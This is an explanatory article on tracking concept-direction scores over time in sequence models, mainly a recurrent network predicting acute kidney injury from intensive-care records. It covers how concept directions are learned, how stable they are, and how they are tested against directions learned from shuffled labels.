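# Tracking concept-direction scores over time in a sequence model before an event

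## What is measured, and in what kind of model

Researchers track a concept direction to follow what a neural network represents internally as it processes a sequence, such as the hourly entries in a hospital record or the words of a text. At each step, the network computes long lists of numbers. Researchers choose a concept that people understand, such as "infection", and find the direction in which those numbers shift when the concept applies. They then measure how far the numbers lie, or have moved, in that direction at each step. Plotted over time, these measurements form a curve, and a rise in the curve before an event people want to prevent may serve as an early warning.

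*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept directions for networks that classify single images, and listed sequences among the kinds of data still to try. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to sequences and applied it to the records of hospital patients at risk of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

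### Activations in a sequence model

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (an ordered list of numbers), multiplies it by weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the resulting vector, called its activation. An image classifier produces one activation per layer for each photograph, whereas a sequence model produces one per layer at every time step. With hourly time steps, a 100-hour hospital stay yields 100 activations in each layer.

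Mincu and colleagues worked with a recurrent network, in which the activation at one step feeds into the computation of the next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write the simplest version as

$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t), \qquad y_t = f(V h_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, for instance one hour of measurements, $h_t$ is the activation, and $y_t$ is the output, for instance a risk. The functions $g$ and $f$ are fixed, and $U$, $W$ and $V$ are the weights. Since $h_{t-1}$ depends on $h_{t-2}$, and so on back to the start, the activation at hour 30 can still reflect a drug the patient received at hour 3, even if the input at hour 30 doesn't include it. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this memory has no fixed length. But the activation is a selective summary of the past, because training favors keeping information that helps the network's predictions,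 and the rest may fade.

The model uses the same weights at every time step, so activations from hour 5 and hour 50 lie in the same space. This makes it reasonable to subtract one from the other or to measure both along a single direction. The direction's meaning could still change from hour to hour, so its stability has to be tested empirically.

Practical recurrent networks add gates, learned switches that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is the best-known design, and the textbook chapter *Modern Recurrent Neural Networks* describes the gated recurrent unit (GRU) as a lighter version of it. Engineers also stack recurrent layers, feeding each layer's activation into the layer above. A three-layer network then has three activations at each time step, and a concept may show up more clearly in one than in the others. Most current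 language models are transformers, which also have an activation in every layer at every step, where a step is a word or a piece of a word.

### Stripes, zebras and the concept direction

Suppose a network labels a photograph "zebra", and an analyst wants to know whether the stripes influenced the label. The usual tool is a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the output. The map may highlight the animal's flank, but because it marks pixels rather than concepts such as stripes, the analyst has to guess whether the network responded to the stripes, the outline or the grass behind.

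Kim and colleagues instead start from a concept, such as stripes. The analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the trained network, and records the activations in one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the concept direction is the vector perpendicular to that surface, pointing to the striped side. They call this vector a concept activation vector (CAV) and the method Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The network needs no retraining, and its own labels need not include stripes. In one test, 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough to reproduce a finding that earlier researchers had made by eye, that a network's representation of a dumbbell included the arm holding it.

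The projection of an activation onto a direction of length one is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. In a toy layer with two numbers and a concept direction of (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (3, 1) has a projection of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. If the activation later becomes (4, 3), the projection is 4.8, so the activation has moved 2.2 units along the concept direction. Kim and colleagues used a closely related measure, cosine similarity, to rank images of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, and the top three were pinstripes. The result is plausible, but it calls for caution because the direction had picked up what tends to appear with chief executives in photographs.

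They also compared their method with saliency maps in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then used accuracy on pictures without captions to test whether each network relied on the image or the caption. The TCAV results closely matched this test. Fifty people who rated saliency maps from two of the networks identified the more important cue 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were highly confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. The experiment covered three classes and two kinds of saliency map, which is too little to reject pixel attributions in general, but it does show that people can misread them with confidence.

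### Why a ranking of inputs cannot express an infection

The gap between inputs and concepts is even wider in hospital records, which have no column for infection. An infected patient may have a fast pulse, fast breathing, an abnormal blood count and a new prescription for antibiotics, but each of these has other causes. Clinicians suspect infection when they see these in combination, and often because of the order in which they appear.

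Mincu and colleagues ranked the inputs to their kidney model using two standard techniques. Occlusion blanks out one input and records how much the prediction changes, while a gradient measures how steeply the prediction responds to a tiny change in one input. A patient-warming blanket ranked first under occlusion, and the two lists of the top fifteen inputs have little in common apart from serum creatinine. Clinicians already use creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to diagnose kidney injury, so its high rank is reassuring but gives a doctor nothing to act on.

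For one patient on antibiotics, the inputs with the ten highest gradients included the antibiotic vancomycin, heart rate and respiratory rate, all of which fit an infection. They also included a sedative, a laxative and an entry about family safety measures. The inputs with the ten highest occlusion scores included no antibiotic. A reader who already suspects an infection can infer it from the gradient list, but the list cannot represent infection as a concept. According to Mincu and colleagues, nobody has thoroughly studied these techniques on sparse data that mix yes-or-no entries with measured values, so some of the oddities may come from the techniques and not from the model. They see a use for both input-level and concept-level explanations, because a concept that covers many inputs doesn't show which of them changed.

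### Encoding, presence and influence

It is easy to say that a model "knows about" infection and mean several things at once. Mincu and colleagues separate three questions:

- Does the model encode the concept? It does, in their sense, if a linear classifier can use the activations to tell sequences that show the concept (the concept group) from comparison sequences (the control group) clearly better than chance.
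- Is the concept present now? This concerns one sequence at one time step, and the projection onto the concept direction is the evidence.
- Does the prediction depend on the concept? Here the relevant quantity is conceptual sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the activation moves slightly along the direction.

The answers to these questions can differ. A network might encode the time of day, because staff take certain measurements every morning, even though its risk estimate does not depend on that part of the activation. The presence score would then rise and fall daily with no effect on the prediction. Conversely, the estimate might respond strongly to any movement along the infection direction in a patient who has no infection. An early warning depends on the concept's presence over time. It also requires that the network encode the concept, since a projection onto a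 direction that the classifier could not learn reliably is noise. The concept does not strictly need to influence the prediction. A score could give warning of an event that the model's own output fails to predict, and might be more useful for that reason.

### Two test beds

Mincu and colleagues tried the method on artificial data, where they had set the ground truth themselves, and on real intensive-care records.

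The artificial set contains 10,000 series of 100 time steps, with ten features of random noise at each step. Two concepts, $C_1$ and $C_2$, are each present in about half of the series, and each affects a separate group of five features. When a concept is present, it begins at a change point, and from then on a sinusoid of fixed frequency and amplitude is added to the noise in its five features. Each concept also has its own label, which switches on at the same change point. A three-layer LSTM with 64 units per layer learned to output both labels at every step. These data can be used to check whether a score responds to the right concept at the right moment, but they cannot show that a score gives advance notice, because each concept begins at the same time as its label.

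The real records come from MIMIC-III, a database that Johnson, Pollard and colleagues compiled from the critical care units of one Boston hospital and described in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (2016). It covers adults admitted between 2001 and 2012 and includes laboratory results, prescriptions and vital signs that nurses verified roughly every hour. After excluding everyone under 18, Mincu and colleagues report 47,296 patients, more than the 38,597 distinct adults Johnson and colleagues count, so the figure may refer to hospital admissions. Mincu and colleagues used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

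Each time step covers one hour and has 70,770 features, of which 32,170 are continuous and 38,600 binary. Nearly all are empty in any given hour. Mincu and colleagues gave every continuous feature a companion flag that records whether a value exists, instead of estimating the missing values. The network therefore receives information about what staff chose to measure as well as what they found. Fourteen of the top fifteen inputs in the occlusion ranking are such flags, so a concept direction learned from this kind of network may reflect what staff suspected as much as the patient's condition.

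At every hour the network estimates the risk of acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* reports that the injury affects 10–20% of adults in hospital and more than half of patients in intensive care. Doctors use serum creatinine and urine output to grade it in three stages under the KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes) classification. *A Machine Learning Algorithm Predicting Acute Kidney Injury in Intensive Care Unit* notes that both measures usually change only after the kidney has begun to fail. The onset in the data is the hour at which a laboratory value met the criteria, so a score that rises some hours earlier, and looks like an early warning, may still be rising after the damage started.

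### How well the two models predict

Three performance measures recur in this work. Suppose that 50 hours out of 1,000 precede a kidney injury, and that a model at a given alarm threshold flags 40 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950. Its recall, the share of true cases that it flags, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of the other hours that it flags, is 10%. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

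Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. Here those are 80% and 90%, so the balanced accuracy is 85%. A model that never raised a flag would be right in 95% of all hours but have a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, also covers every threshold but plots precision against recall. Its chance level is the share of positive cases, which is 0.05 in the example. When positives are rare, AUPRC gives a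 less optimistic picture than AUROC, because even a modest false-positive rate over many negative hours can produce false alarms that far outnumber the correct flags.

On 1,000 artificial test series, the LSTM reached an accuracy of 95.34%, an AUROC of 0.9274 and an AUPRC of 0.8511. The kidney model, which has three stacked recurrent layers, reached an AUROC of 0.798 and an AUPRC of 0.491. The main text and the supplement give different cell types (LSTM in one, GRU in the other), and the supplement gives the AUPRC as 44.6%. Given one hour that precedes an injury and one that does not, the kidney model ranks them correctly about four times in five. Some other kidney models have exceeded an AUROC of 0.90 on their developers' own data, but the patients and prediction windows differed, so the results are only loosely comparable. The kidney model's middling performance limits what concept scores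 can show, because a score may stay flat before an injury if the network never picked up the signs.

### Learn, score, test, read

The procedure has four steps, and they are the same for a hospital model and a language model.

1. Learn the direction. Choose a concept group and a control group, fix the stretch of each sequence that shows the concept (the window of interest), collect the activations from it, and train a linear classifier to separate the groups. The unit vector perpendicular to its boundary is the concept direction.
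2. Score new sequences. At each time step, project the activation onto the direction, which gives a level score, or project the change in activation over a fixed number of steps (the lag), which gives a difference score. Mincu and colleagues used the change in activation throughout, under the name temporal concept alignment (tCA).
3. Test the scores against chance. Shuffle the concept and control labels, learn new directions from the shuffled data, and see how large a score such meaningless directions produce.
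4. Read the curve against the event. Fix the onset without reference to the score, then establish how long before it the score rises, how often the same rise occurs in sequences where no event follows, and whether something other than the concept could have caused it.

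## Learning a concept direction from time windows

A hospital stay may show an infection on the third day but no trace of one on the first, whereas the stripes in a photograph don't change over time. To learn a concept direction from sequences, an analyst must therefore choose which patients to compare and which hours of their stays to use. Both choices affect what the direction measures.

### Concept and control groups

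Mincu and colleagues selected their groups by applying rules to the hospital records. One concept concerns non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), a class of painkillers that can damage the kidneys. In the concept group, patients start with normal kidney function, receive an NSAID and later develop a kidney injury. The controls also go from normal function to injury, but without receiving an NSAID beforehand.

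Both groups end in kidney injury, so the classifier has to separate them by whatever distinguishes injuries that follow the drug from other injuries. If the controls had kept healthy kidneys, the direction would have pointed largely towards injury in general. The design captures the difference the drug makes only loosely, because the records do not establish that the drug caused any particular injury.

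The details of a rule also matter. Mincu and colleagues left out aspirin because including it would have meant calculating doses. For "antibiotics", their stand-in for bacterial infection, the main text gives 18 drugs but the supplement lists 36. They also built a deliberately circular concept from kidney injury itself, to check that the method finds something the network should encode. For this they compared 81 admissions that reached stage 2 with 80 that had no injury. Because the controls had no hour of injury, their end point was a random hour.

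A suitable control group is hard to find for some kinds of data. In *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data*, Brenner, Knispel and colleagues (2024) learned concept directions from electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record electrical activity in the brain. Unlike random photographs, realistic random brain signals are hard to obtain, so they used random stretches of EEG from unrelated patients as the control group. They suggest that comparing one concept with another, as in the NSAID design, may suit such signals better.

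Patients who receive an NSAID may also be younger than those who don't, or stay longer, and a classifier could separate the groups by these differences instead of by the drug. Mincu and colleagues therefore used equal numbers of patients in the two groups and matched them on age, sex, length of stay, time from admission to injury, and death in hospital. Matching on time to injury is especially important in a recurrent network because its activations may drift during a stay, and the direction might otherwise reflect how long patients had been in hospital instead of whether they received the drug.

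To match patients, they put each trait on a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The distance between two patients is the sum of the absolute differences. Two patients who differ by 0.2 standard deviations in age and 0.4 in length of stay, and agree on everything else, are 0.6 apart. The Munkres algorithm then finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. This can work better than giving each patient the nearest control in turn, because the nearest control for one patient may be the only acceptable one for another. Matching accounts only for the listed traits, so other differences, such as the reason for prescribing a painkiller, can still affect the direction.

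### Three ways to use a window

The window of interest runs from a start time $t_{start}$ to an end time $t_{end}$. In the artificial series, it began at the change point and ended 25 steps later. For kidney injury, Mincu and colleagues tried the last 12 and the last 24 hours before the injury. For NSAIDs, they also tried the whole period from the drug to the injury. Brenner and colleagues based their windows on the start and end times that specialists had marked for each event in an EEG.

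With $a_t$ as the activation of one layer at step $t$, Mincu and colleagues turned a window into training data in three ways:

- The end-point strategy uses only $a_{t_{end}}$, on the assumption that the last moment sums up what led to it.
- The every-step strategy uses the activations throughout the window as separate examples, on the assumption that each step shows part of the concept. For the hospital data, they took about ten steps per patient at equal intervals. Random steps gave similar results.
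- The difference strategy uses $a_{t_{end}} - a_{t_{start}}$, on the assumption that the concept lies in the change.

For the linear classifier, logistic regression is a common choice. It estimates the probability $p$ that an activation $a$ comes from the concept group:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}, \qquad v = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. Dividing $w$ by its length gives the concept direction $v$. Analysts often divide each number in the activation by a scale factor before training. They must then divide each weight by the same factor before computing $v$, or the direction will not apply to the original activations.

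### Accuracy inside and outside the window

Mincu and colleagues tested the classifiers with 100 bootstrap resamples, which are random samples taken with replacement. They fitted a classifier to each resample and measured its accuracy on data left out of that resample. The table gives the average accuracies in percent, and the first layer is the one nearest the input.

| Concept | Training data | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
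|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial $C_1$ | End point | 93.5 | 94.3 | 95.5 |
| | Every step | 89.0 | 89.1 | 91.6 |
| | Difference | 71.4 | 73.0 | 76.4 |
| Artificial $C_2$ | End point | 85.3 | 89.9 | 92.2 |
| | Every step | 91.8 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| | Difference | 70.0 | 72.3 | 74.2 |
| Kidney injury | End point | 91.2 | 87.0 | 80.8 |
| | Every step, last 24 hours | 88.5 | 82.0 | 76.2 |
| | Difference over 12 hours | 90.0 | 85.2 | 75.0 |
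| NSAIDs | Every step, last 24 hours | 79.6 | 66.5 | 60.3 |
| | Every step, drug to injury | 82.9 | 70.7 | 65.7 |
| | Difference, drug to injury | 75.2 | 72.2 | 67.9 |

On the artificial data, the difference strategy reaches 70 to 76% accuracy, while the other two reach 85 to 95%. Half of its classifiers also fail the significance test after correction for multiple comparisons. Noise probably explains part of the gap. Subtracting one noisy activation from another doubles the variance of the noise if the noise in each is independent. If the noise is also normally distributed, this alone would reduce an accuracy of 90% to about 82%.

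On the kidney data, the end-point strategy had the highest held-out accuracy in every layer, at 81 to 91%. It also did well on new patients at the hour of injury. But when Mincu and colleagues applied it to every hour of those patients' stays, it classified only about 30% of the concept group's hours correctly, compared with about 40% for the difference strategy.

Mincu and colleagues suspect that both strategies overfit to a single moment. An end-point classifier is trained on only the hour of injury for injured patients, so it can use anything peculiar to that hour. For example, the record can show an injury only if a laboratory test took place, and the network's inputs include a flag for each test. The control group's random hour may contain no test. This difference would separate the groups well at the end point but be useless an hour earlier. The every-step strategy trains the classifier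 on several hours per patient, so a clue confined to one hour helps much less. The every-step strategy generalized best across time, and they used it with the 24-hour window for the rest of their hospital analysis.

The 30% figure is not as bad as it looks, however, because the test counted every hour of a concept patient's stay as positive, including days on which the kidneys worked normally. A direction that responded only as the injury approached would score poorly, even though it would make a good early warning. The test would also give a high score to a direction that had picked up a lasting trait of the patients. It therefore supports the view that the every-step strategy is more consistent, but cannot show that it follows the injury more closely.

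For NSAIDs, there was no end-point classifier because both groups end in injury by design. The every-step direction classified about 55 to 65% of hours correctly in other patients, and the difference direction gave unstable results. Results for antibiotics were similarly weak, at 61 to 65% on held-out data. A third comparison between women and men who developed an injury did no better than chance. The network had not received sex as an input, so it may not encode sex, but Mincu and colleagues point out that a mixed group of patients or a badly chosen window could produce the same failure.

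Low accuracy can also mean that the concept doesn't correspond to a single direction. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) give the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The network can keep the four animals in separate clusters and still place the striped ones, tigers and zebras, at opposite corners of a square, where no straight line divides them from the lions and cows. Something similar could happen with "antibiotics", which covers many drugs and infections. Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region, which they find with a classifier that allows curved boundaries. They also define a concept density, the average similarity of an activation to the concept examples minus its average similarity to the controls. An analyst could plot this density over time, but could no longer read the score simply as movement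 along one line.

### Classifier weights and group means

A simpler way to get a direction is to average the activations in each group and subtract the control mean from the concept mean. This direction can differ widely from the classifier's weight vector when the components of the activations are correlated.

Suppose that an activation has two numbers, and that an infection raises the first by 2 but does not change the second. Within both the infected and uninfected groups, each number has a standard deviation of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both depend on how many entries staff make in an hour. The difference between the group means points in the direction (1, 0). A threshold halfway between the means along that direction classifies 84% of cases correctly.

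A classifier can do better by subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first to cancel the shared fluctuation. When both numbers are high, busy staff are a likely explanation. The classifier's unit direction is (0.78, −0.62), about 39 degrees from the mean difference, and it classifies 95% of cases correctly.

Each direction has a weakness for tracking a patient over time. If some other process raises the second number by 1, the score on the classifier's direction falls by 0.62 even though the infection hasn't changed, while the mean-difference score stays the same. If a busy hour raises both numbers by 1, the mean-difference score rises by 1 and the classifier's score by only 0.16. The classifier's direction is therefore the better choice as long as the numbers keep varying together as they did in the training window, which they may not do outside it.

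Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, place the two directions on one scale:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the group means, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the numbers in an activation vary, separately and together, within the groups. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a positive number. A small $\lambda$ corrects fully for correlated variation, as a classifier does, while a very large $\lambda$ removes the correction, so that $w_\lambda$ points along $\Delta\mu$. Sadeghi and Becker used directions from this family to detect truthful answers and positive reviews in three language models. The best direction reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on new examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain mean difference.

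But a direction can separate examples with and without a concept well and still not point where the concept moves the activation. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured this with pairs of images that were identical except for the concept, such as a time stamp added to a photograph of skin. The change in activation within a pair gives the true direction. Across all 13 convolutional layers of an image network and three datasets, the mean difference lay closer to the true direction, while the classifier weights separated the groups better. They recommend the mean difference when the direction must be accurate, but say classifier weights may be better for deciding whether a concept is present. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) borrows terms from brain imaging, calling the weights a "filter" for reading the concept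 and the mean difference the "pattern" that the concept leaves in the activations.

In large networks, the gap between filter and pattern can be much wider than 39 degrees. Cosine similarity measures this gap, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 a right angle. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), on how language models handle conflicting instructions, reports an average absolute cosine of 0.069 between mean differences and logistic-regression weights, although both separated the classes cleanly. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which covers 150 classifiers on two language models, the median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other. The cosine between the pattern calculated from each classifier and the difference between the means was 0.99.

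Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) partly disagree in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, because the methods they compared converged on similar directions. Different penalties on large weights could explain part of the disagreement, since a heavy penalty pulls a classifier towards the mean difference, as a large $\lambda$ does in the formula above.

Mincu and colleagues used classifier weights, which suits their aim of judging whether a concept is present. But their scores extend well beyond the training window, where the correlations that shaped the weights may no longer hold. Computing the curve with both kinds of direction takes little extra work. A rise that appears in only one curve may depend on how the analyst learned the direction rather than on the concept.

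### Agreement between samples

A different set of patients would have given a somewhat different direction. We can infer little from accuracy about how much the direction would change, because many boundaries in a space with hundreds of dimensions can separate the same two groups.

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on 25 topics in English, Hausa and Yoruba, and ran them through four language models. To measure how reliable the concept directions were, they split the topics at random into two halves, computed a mean difference from each half and took the cosine between the two directions. They repeated this for 100 splits. They kept all messages on one topic in the same half, because sharing topics between halves would have made the directions look more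 alike. With hospital records, the same precaution means keeping all of one patient's hours in the same half.

With activations from the last token of each message, average agreement was 0.74 to 0.87 in English but only 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. Where agreement was lowest (0.101), a classifier on the same layer still identified the sentiment of 62.5% of new pairs. Two analysts with different samples could both have reported a classifier that beat chance but plotted scores along nearly perpendicular directions.

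Each half has only half the data, so the figures understate how well two full samples would agree. The standard Spearman–Brown correction, $2r/(1+r)$, raises an agreement $r$ of 0.870 to 0.93 and 0.101 to 0.18. The Yoruba direction would therefore still be mostly noise if learned from the full sample.

High agreement is not enough either. In one model, the layer with the most stable Yoruba direction had an agreement of 0.943, but that direction was almost identical (cosine 0.997) to one that separates long sentences from short ones. Said and colleagues therefore excluded layers where the sentiment direction overlapped too much with sentence length.

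Bootstrapping is another way to check whether a learned direction is stable. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) applies it to classifiers with 2,049 parameters trained on 64 examples, grouped into 32 pairs. It resamples the pairs 200 times, retrains the classifier each time, and counts the direction as stable if the new directions have an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. This test is more lenient than splitting the data, because a bootstrap sample contains on average about 63% of the original pairs, so each new direction is learned from much of the same data as the original.

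Mean differences tend to vary less than classifier weights. Said and colleagues found higher agreement for mean differences in all 23 cases they could compare, and the confidence interval for the gap excluded zero in 17. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares five versions of each direction, each trained without a different fifth of the data. Between the two least similar versions, the median cosine was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the mean difference. Mincu and colleagues report how accurate their resampled classifiers were but not how closely the directions agreed, so the stability of the kidney and NSAID directions is unknown.

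### Layers and sample size

Each layer has its own activation space, so each needs its own direction. In the artificial data, accuracy mostly rises with depth, by up to seven points from the first layer to the third. In the kidney data, with the every-step strategy and the 24-hour window, accuracy falls with depth, by 12 points for kidney injury and 19 for NSAIDs. Pahde and colleagues note that image networks tend to represent simple features such as color in early layers and more abstract concepts closer to the output. The kidney results do not fit that pattern well, since the network predicts kidney injury and one would expect to find that concept near the output. The deeper layers may represent a forecast for the next 48 hours more than the patient's present state, but Mincu and colleagues did not test this.

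Neighboring layers can also be nearly interchangeable. Sadeghi and Becker chose in advance a layer slightly before the middle of each language model. When they later tried ten depths, the chosen layer's average AUROC was within 0.004 of the best. Where the choice matters more, as in the kidney network, analysts will overstate the result if they try every layer and keep the one with the most striking curve. Said and colleagues avoided this by choosing layers on ten topics and measuring agreement on the other fifteen. Brenner and colleagues reported results for the last four layers of their network.

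The number of examples varies widely between studies. Brenner and colleagues used 75 per concept, a third of them for validation, and repeated the procedure on 100 random resamples. To study the effect of sample size, Wenkmann and Garreau kept the concept examples fixed and drew between 10 and 300 random controls. For images, tables, text and combinations of images and text, the variance of the direction fell roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of controls. For a given computing time, directions computed by mean difference varied least.

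Their result covers only the variation that comes from the controls. Adding controls cannot remove the error caused by a small or unrepresentative concept group. Hospital data also limit the number of controls, because each additional match for the same patient is likely to be worse.

The kidney-injury concept uses 161 admissions, and each recurrent layer has 200 units. With fewer examples than dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate the training data perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only accuracy on held-out data is informative. The every-step strategy with the 24-hour window raises the number of examples to 1,171, but these are hours from the same 161 stays. Neighboring hours of one stay resemble each other, so adding more of them improves the direction much less than adding new patients would.

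## Testing the scores against directions learned from shuffled labels

A linear classifier trained on meaningless labels still produces a direction, and a new patient's scores along that direction still rise and fall. The analyst therefore needs to know how accurate a classifier appears, and how large the scores become, when the labels carry no information.

Mincu and colleagues trained classifiers on shuffled concept and control labels for two tests. The accuracy test compares the accuracy of these classifiers with that of a classifier trained on the real labels, so its result applies to the direction as a whole. The score test applies to one patient, comparing the patient's scores along the concept direction with the same patient's scores along directions learned from shuffled labels. A direction for infection may pass the accuracy test easily, while the scores of a patient without an infection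 look no different from chance.

### The accuracy test

Suppose three patients have an infection and four do not. There are 35 ways to label three of the seven patients as infected, and if the activations contain no information about infection, each is equally likely to be the real labeling. An analyst can train a classifier on each labeling and compare the accuracies. If the real labels give the highest accuracy, the p-value is 1/35, or about 0.03, because uninformative labels would rank first that often by chance.

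The kidney-injury concept has 81 admissions in one group and 80 in the other, which allows about $10^{47}$ labelings, so an analyst can only try a random sample. If $r$ out of $R$ shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{r+1}{R+1},$$

the form that *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) gives for its tests. The added 1 counts the real labeling as one of the possibilities. Without it, $p$ would be zero whenever no shuffle matched the real result, and no finite number of shuffles can justify a zero.

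The number of shuffles also limits how small $p$ can get. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports a $p$ of 1/201, or about 0.005, for all five representations it covers, because classifiers trained on the 200 shuffles never performed as well as those trained on the real labels. The p-values therefore do not reflect the differences in classifier performance between the five representations.

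Mincu and colleagues shuffled the labels ten times in each of 100 bootstrap resamples and measured balanced accuracy and AUROC each time. They called a direction significant if it beat the shuffled results on every measure with $p$ below 0.05. The directions for kidney injury, NSAIDs and antibiotics all passed. The antibiotics direction passed with $p$ below 0.001, even though it classified only 61 to 65% of held-out hours correctly. A direction with a small p-value is unlikely to be pure noise, but it may still be a poor guide to any one patient.

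### The sex concept

Mincu and colleagues tried to learn a direction for sex because earlier researchers had found that a network of the same design predicted kidney injury less well in women than in men. They compared 500 hours from women with 500 from men. They trained a classifier for each combination of three time windows and three layers, and none of the nine passed the test. The supplement gives average accuracies of 49 to 52%, with no p-value below 0.16. The main text gives a wider range of 47 to 59%, perhaps because it includes individual resamples.

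The test may have failed because there were too few patients to detect a weak signal, so it doesn't show that the network ignores sex. At about ten hours per patient, the 500 hours for each sex come from roughly 50 people. If each of these 100 or so patients counts as one independent case, the accuracy of guessing has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and a classifier needs about 58% accuracy to reach $p = 0.05$. A direction with a true accuracy of 55% would then fail the test about three times in four.

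The network could also encode sex in a way that no flat boundary captures, and Mincu and colleagues do not take the failure as evidence that the model does not use information about sex.

They also found that the network performed about equally well for both sexes, with an AUROC of 0.86 for women and 0.84 for men. Both figures are well above the 0.798 they report for all patients, so this evaluation probably differed in some way. Equal performance doesn't show whether the network encodes sex either, since a network could use sex to predict equally well for both groups.

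### Shuffling admissions instead of hours

A permutation test is valid only if the shuffled data could have arisen by chance in the same way as the real data. In the real data, every hour of an admission has the same label. The kidney-injury direction used 1,171 hours from 161 admissions, or about seven hours each. If an analyst shuffles the labels hour by hour, most admissions end up with some hours in each group. The analyst should instead shuffle the labels between whole admissions.

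The error matters because hours from the same admission resemble each other. With $N$ hours in all, $m$ hours per admission and an average correlation of $\rho$ between hours of the same admission, the data carry about as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent hours. If the hours of an admission were unrelated, all 1,171 would count. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 283, and with identical hours it drops to 161. The standard deviation of an accuracy obtained by guessing is $0.5/\sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}}$, which gives 1.5, 3.0 and 3.9 percentage points in the three cases. Shuffling by hour produces the narrowest of these null distributions whatever the true correlation is, so chance results look significant too often.

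The kidney-injury direction's lowest accuracy in any layer, 76%, is more than six standard deviations above chance (50%), even if each admission counts only once. The evidence for the NSAID direction is weaker. Its accuracy in the third layer was 60.3% on 952 hours from about 130 admissions. That is more than six standard deviations above chance if every hour counts separately, but only 2.4 if each admission counts once. The result would still be significant at the 0.05 level, but it might not be after correcting for the number of layers and windows tried.

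Mincu and colleagues do not say whether they shuffled hours or admissions, so anyone who reuses their code should check this first. Their results give some cause for concern because the antibiotics direction passed comfortably at 61% accuracy, while the three difference classifiers that failed after correction on the artificial data had accuracies of 72 to 74%. Those classifiers learned from 100 series, with one difference per series, whereas the antibiotics data included several hours from each admission. Treating those hours as independent in the null distribution would help to explain why the less accurate direction passed.

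A related mistake is to split an admission's hours between the training data and the held-out data. The classifier can then learn to recognize individual patients and appear accurate even if the model's activations contain no trace of the concept. Shuffling labels by admission exposes this leak, because the shuffled classifiers also score far above 50%, but shuffling by hour hides it. Mincu and colleagues probably kept each patient's hours together, because a classifier that recognized patients would have learned which of them were women, and the accuracy of the sex direction stayed at about 50%.

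If an analyst has matched the groups, the shuffle should preserve the matching. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, word length could have produced a false result, so the shuffles swap labels only between words of equal or similar length. For matched patients, the analyst can toss a coin for each pair to decide whether its two members swap labels. Age and length of stay then remain balanced in every shuffle, as they were in the real groups.

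### A band around one patient's scores

For the score test, the analyst keeps the permuted-label directions and applies them to a patient whom no classifier saw in training. If $u_k$ is the direction from the $k$-th shuffle and $L$ is the lag, the difference score at step $t$ is

$$s_t^{(k)} = u_k \cdot (a_t - a_{t-L}).$$

A thousand shuffles give a thousand scores at every step. Their spread shows how large the patient's scores can get at that step when the direction has no meaning. Mincu and colleagues drew this spread as a shaded band behind each layer's curve and took a score outside the band as a sign that the concept was present.

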